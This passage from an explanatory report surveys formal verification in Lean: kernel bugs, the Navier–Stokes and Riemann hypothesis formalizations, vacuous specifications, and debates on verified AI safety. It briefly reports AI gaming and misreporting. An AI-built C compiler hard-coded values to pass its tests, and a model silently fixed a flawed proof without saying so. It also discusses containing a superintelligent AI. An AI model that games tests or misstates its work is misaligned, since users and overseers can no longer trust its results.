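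Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared a second checker to a spare car that someone tows everywhere and that fails when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and the HOL systems build complicated definitions out of a few simple axioms outside the kernel, so mistakes there can't produce a contradiction. (He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.)

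Part of this was out of date within two days. OpenAI had helped search the Lean kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and had found several more errors, all of which nanoda caught, de Moura reported. These errors came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof that someone had presented as real, so Paulson's observation about practice may still hold. His point about size also stands, because the bug was in the sort of machinery he would keep out of a kernel.

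Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. Since October, Lean has come with four besides the official one, and a single command runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a Lean proof, written by Claude under Joachim Breitner's supervision, that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is slightly circular. It would fail only if a bug in the official kernel had also let through a faulty proof about con-leche, or if the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program had a bug. A translation into Rust, con-ron, protects against the second possibility, since two compilers are unlikely to share an error. De Moura admits that rechecking doesn't yet scale to the largest projects. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a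 billion.

A correct kernel would still be worthless if the rules it enforces led to contradictions. Type theory and modern set theory both began as responses to one such contradiction, Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Set theory has axioms that rule out such a set, while type theory makes it a syntax error to write one down. In his assessment of Lean's reliability, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate such a theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, this modest extension of set theory would be too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly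 when it has one in that extended set theory.

The remaining danger is an undiscovered bug in the software, which is more pressing now that AI models are good at finding bugs. Patrick Hulin found another kernel error, which Lean's developers fixed on July 22, by searching with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). However, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Kumar's disproof was also a demonstration, and reviewers, including Claude, could see that it cheated. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether, within a year, a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. For now, a wrong or incomplete statement is much more likely than a kernel exploit, since Buzzard found dozens of incomplete statements in a single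 release.

### When the prose and the code disagree

Even if all four answers are yes, the written proof that accompanies the code may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the AI is given a correct formal statement of a theorem and must produce a proof, and any proof that Lean accepts will do. In the second, the AI must faithfully translate a whole text, including each definition, lemma and argument. Success at the first task does not show whether the original argument was right.

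In one small example, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but a user who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

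Their main case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", so that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force breaks down in finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean formalization. One lemma in the paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction, and bounds the solution φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. The two versions differ in how many derivatives of F they need:

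- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers k. The paper uses four extra derivatives to get terms that shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof needs a fifth because it uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴. Since it assumes more about F, the Lean lemma is weaker than the one in the paper. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the same quantity in different terms and by different arguments.

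This does not cast doubt on the blow-up theorem, because its Lean proof compiles with the weaker lemma. Bastounis and colleagues show that the code does not verify the paper line by line, but they accept that it shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Anyone who uses the four-derivative estimate elsewhere would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked.

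Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating whole texts faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, but one can approach the answer by running the program for longer and longer, guessing "never stops" until the program stops. The guess eventually becomes right and stays right, although we can't always tell when it has. They rank problems by how many of these limiting processes a solution would have to nest inside one another. The halting problem needs one, but they find that no finite number is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose.

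Buzzard's Fermat example suggests why ambiguity could be this hard. "Natural number" sometimes includes 0, and a reader may choose whichever meaning makes the theorem true. A translator that always had to choose this way would need to determine which of two statements is true, and no algorithm can do that for all statements about whole numbers.

But results of this kind apply to methods that must work on every possible text. They don't show that a typical paper is hard to translate, and a translator who is unsure can ask the author. No algorithm can find proofs in every case either, yet AI systems prove difficult theorems. The hardness result gives good reason to distrust any promise of perfect translation for all mathematics. It has little bearing on a theorem whose formal statement experts have read and approved, because its Lean proof doesn't have to match any prose.

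### A proof with no paper

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case, since its proof came with no written version to compare. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already had a two-line formal statement of it that experts had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. People could therefore settle whether the formal statement was faithful by reading it and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

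The remaining checks took about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorem used only the three standard axioms. The kernel Nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another kernel, con-leche, accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Both worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the kernels. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem's statement exactly matched Mathlib's. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

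A human referee could probably not give as much assurance as a Lean check about an argument this long. Yet nobody can explain the proof from beginning to end. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) notes that Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the proof, and that he chose not to publish a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages.

Some mathematicians don't think a Lean check is enough for them to know a result. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He would claim to know a result only after studying it and convincing himself. Mathematicians also rely on authority for most of the theorems they cite, since few reread the proofs of everything they use. A Lean check is a better authority than a referee's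 word because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it.

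## Whether checking extends to software and to claims about the world

Software is the obvious next target for formal proof because programming languages, like mathematics, have exact rules. Szegedy, who counted reasoning about programs as mathematics, argued in his 2019 draft that a system trained on formal mathematics could also learn to write programs. A user would describe a task in ordinary language, and the system would return a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

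By 2025 Szegedy was making a similar argument about AI safety. TWIML AI's podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is open to error and subversion, with formal reasoning that a machine can check. Szegedy, then chief scientist of Morph Labs, sees formal reasoning as a robust path to safe AI and as a source of reliable training data for models that surpass human scientists in particular fields.

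Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, offers a more concrete plan in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He proposes rebuilding the software that everything else depends on, layer by layer, with proofs, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers. AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and he thinks tests are too easy to game. For instance, a C compiler that AI agents built for Anthropic hard-coded values to pass its test suite. A proof covers every possible input, and if two components are each proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is guaranteed to work too. Where a specification is hard to write, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having AI prove that a fast one always gives the same result.

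Harmonic and Axiom make similar claims. Both companies have products to sell, and de Moura's plan would put Lean at the center of the software industry, so their results are better evidence than their forecasts.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Szegedy's 2019 draft also identified a serious difficulty in learning to write programs from ordinary-language requests alone. If a program does what the user asked, the system could already translate the request. If it doesn't, the system can't detect the mistake from the request, and so can't learn from it. This is partly why Szegedy wanted to start with mathematics. A mistranslated theorem is still a usable exercise for a prover, but a mistranslated request leads to a program that provably does the wrong thing.

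For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the AI might write a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order, with ties allowed. This program meets it:

```lean
def emptySort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [emptySort]
```

The program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The theorem states that each number in the output is at most as large as every number after it. An empty list has no numbers to be out of order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts it.

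The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, meaning that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that every input number appear somewhere in the output would still let a program turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. With both conditions, each input has exactly one acceptable output, because the smallest number has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. A proof that the program meets both conditions therefore guarantees the right list for every input, including untested ones. It doesn't guarantee that the program is fast or that the user wanted ascending order.

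AI systems have produced verified code with missing conditions. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve a standard set of small tasks in Dafny, using another team's published method. Dafny is a language in which programmers write conditions on a program's result next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove them automatically. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no condition on the result at all. For these, the verifier had mostly confirmed that the code was well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a property defined in a separate specification.

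That last figure exaggerates the problem, since a condition can be meaningful without such a reference, and the published method did not require one. But it does show that an acceptance rate alone is a nearly useless measure of correctness. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program without the reference. On one benchmark, 14.8% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for 5, 3, 7 passes.

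### The two bugs in lean-zip

De Moura's main evidence that his plan can work is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. AI agents wrote lean-zip in Lean and verified it with little human guidance. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

This theorem has the same weakness as the first sorting specification, because two functions that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that lean-zip follows the zlib format is that it passed the original library's tests.

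The blogger kirancodes then had Claude attack the library, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

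One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. An archive records the size of its data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure. A 156-byte file that listed its data size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory, but the computer's 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program can write far more data than fits. No proof about lean-zip's own code could have revealed this, because such proofs assume the runtime works correctly.

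The result is encouraging for verification because the bugs were all in parts that the proofs did not cover. But it is also partly due to Lean itself, which prevents most memory errors even in unverified code.

### How often AI produces verified code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models ready-made formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. A few of the specifications had trivial solutions.

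Recent success rates are much lower when AI also has to write the specification. On a set of 687 competition problems, Vempaty and colleagues' system turned the problem into working verified code in 7.8% of attempts. The best earlier result was 5.5%, with GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 reached 1.9% with a single attempt per problem. These models are no longer the newest. On CLEVER, an easier benchmark of 161 short tasks in Lean, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup.

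Success is more common when an exact specification already exists. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on verified software from Rocq into Lean and proved that the translations matched the originals. The models completed 97% of this work on their own. The original served as the specification, so nobody had to decide what "correct" meant. De Moura's idea of using a slow, simple program as a specification has the same advantage.

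Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. This project also started from existing work, taking its specifications from fuzzing programs, each of which feeds varied inputs to a library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs would never crash on any input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib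 follows the published standard, while lean-zip's main theorem does not establish conformance to that standard.

However, a program can avoid crashing and still give wrong answers. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) add that the fuzzing programs were not written as specifications. Each one uses a library in only one way, so the proof does not cover an application that calls the same functions in a different order. The researchers are building replacements meant to cover every application that uses a library properly.

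Anthropic's proofs are at least about the code that runs. AI can also write a simplified model of an existing program and prove things about the model instead. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, warn that such a model may not match the program. They cite a benchmark in which models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. When asked to model one program's version of Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the textbook description.

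### When the subject is not code

Running a model and a program on the same inputs can reveal a mismatch between them, but when the model describes a patient, a power grid or a person's wishes, only the model is formal.

Suppose doctors give a patient 100 mg of a drug every six hours, and half the drug in the body disappears between doses. The amount just after each dose is 100 mg, then 150, then 175, and a short proof shows that it never exceeds 200 mg. If the patient has weak kidneys and takes twelve hours to clear half the drug, the amount climbs to about 341 mg. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the drug clears faster than it does in this patient.

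Statistics has the same problem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes between the claim in a paper, the artefact a computer runs (such as a script), and the verdict the artefact returns (such as "p < 0.05"). A good tool makes the verdict reliable for that script, but it can't confirm that the script tests the claim.

Human wishes are even harder to formalize because people disagree about them. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgments, and that somebody has to decide what "correct" means. A public formal specification makes those judgments easier to inspect, but it does not resolve disagreements about them.

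Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks AI safety researchers expect too much of it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools, and that a proof treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant to the real system.

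He also criticized *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. In his view this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. His example was a proposal to require proof that any DNA a synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does, and he estimated that the proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

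He also did not think verified software could replace general AI. Machine learning will remain better at many tasks, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing what it says.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce since that talk, which weakens objections based on how hard software is to verify. But easier proofs don't make the world model more accurate.

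David Dalrymple, lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since changed his priorities for a different reason. Until 2026 he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK research agency ARIA. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said his plan had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree, through international coordination, to use AI only in a provably safe way. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible, mainly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He now expects both rogue AI and many well-behaved AI systems, and wants the well-behaved systems to use proofs to cooperate against the rogue ones. His own work has shifted to training AI to be wise.

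Dalrymple still defends the engineering. He would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and give it only problems that have exactly one right answer and specifications people can audit. Sorting a list is a small example, if the specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. The AI has no choice about the output, so it can't hide anything harmful in it. For the design of a protective mask, he would add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualifies. He guesses that such tasks account for 5% to 12% of GDP, so even if he is right, most economic activity falls outside the method.

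Dalrymple also thinks that adequate world models are possible for power grids, supply chains and drug manufacturing, because the science at that scale is largely settled and good scientific theories are simple. Checking the models might take hundreds of thousands of scientists. He and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less than they seem to, because Dalrymple proposes proving that an automated factory can make only masks, not that a genetic sequence is harmless. His case is plausible for engineered systems that people understand well, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection still holds for much of medicine.

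### Whether a checked proof needs a reader

Proving programs correct met influential criticism long before AI could write the proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that such proofs would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. As Kallel and El Louadi summarize the argument in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), a theorem becomes reliable because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Proofs about programs never go through this process because they are so long and mechanical that nobody reads them. De Millo and colleagues added that real programs keep changing and have complicated specifications.

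Two of the three restated the argument after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, direct it at mathematics under the headings of specification, regress and utility:

- **Specification:** Someone has to check the definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2, but a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to find a definition that excluded such cases.
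- **Regress:** Trusting a Lean proof means trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath, all of which people wrote.
- **Utility:** A proof that nobody can read conveys only that the theorem is true, and teaches no one a method.

The regress argument is the weakest. DeMillo and Lipton blame the false Collatz proof on blind spots that Lean's kernel shared with nanoda, but the two had unrelated bugs, and more independent kernels are now available. The utility argument has some force in mathematics but little in software, where users of a compression library want it to work and don't need to learn anything from the proof. The specification argument is stronger for software than for mathematics, because experts usually agree on what a famous conjecture means, while a request for a program may leave important details undecided.

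Supporters of verification reply that a machine-checked proof doesn't need a reader. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering, partly because the checker rejects a language model's bad proofs. This is a good answer to the worry about unread proofs, since nobody has to read Anthropic's 180 million lines to rely on them. AI can also redo a proof when the code changes. But as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, the checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

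Kallel and El Louadi explain why a better checker would not help. To compare a formal specification with a user's request, a machine needs a formal version of the request, and whether that version is right is the same problem again. Eventually someone has to judge, without a proof, that the formal text means what the user wanted.

The judgment may still be easy, and it may not require a human. Most programmers can check the two sorting conditions in a minute. AI can help too, although Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

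Testing can also expose a weak specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes taking deliberately altered programs that fail ordinary tests and checking whether they still meet the specification. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would meet a sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order, so the check would reveal that the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This supplies some of the learning signal that Szegedy found missing, but only as far as the tests reflect what the user wants. People also reviewed every specification in the project and found defects, including some in published standards. The 1979 argument therefore still applies to specifications, which become trustworthy when people read them, use them and find their mistakes.
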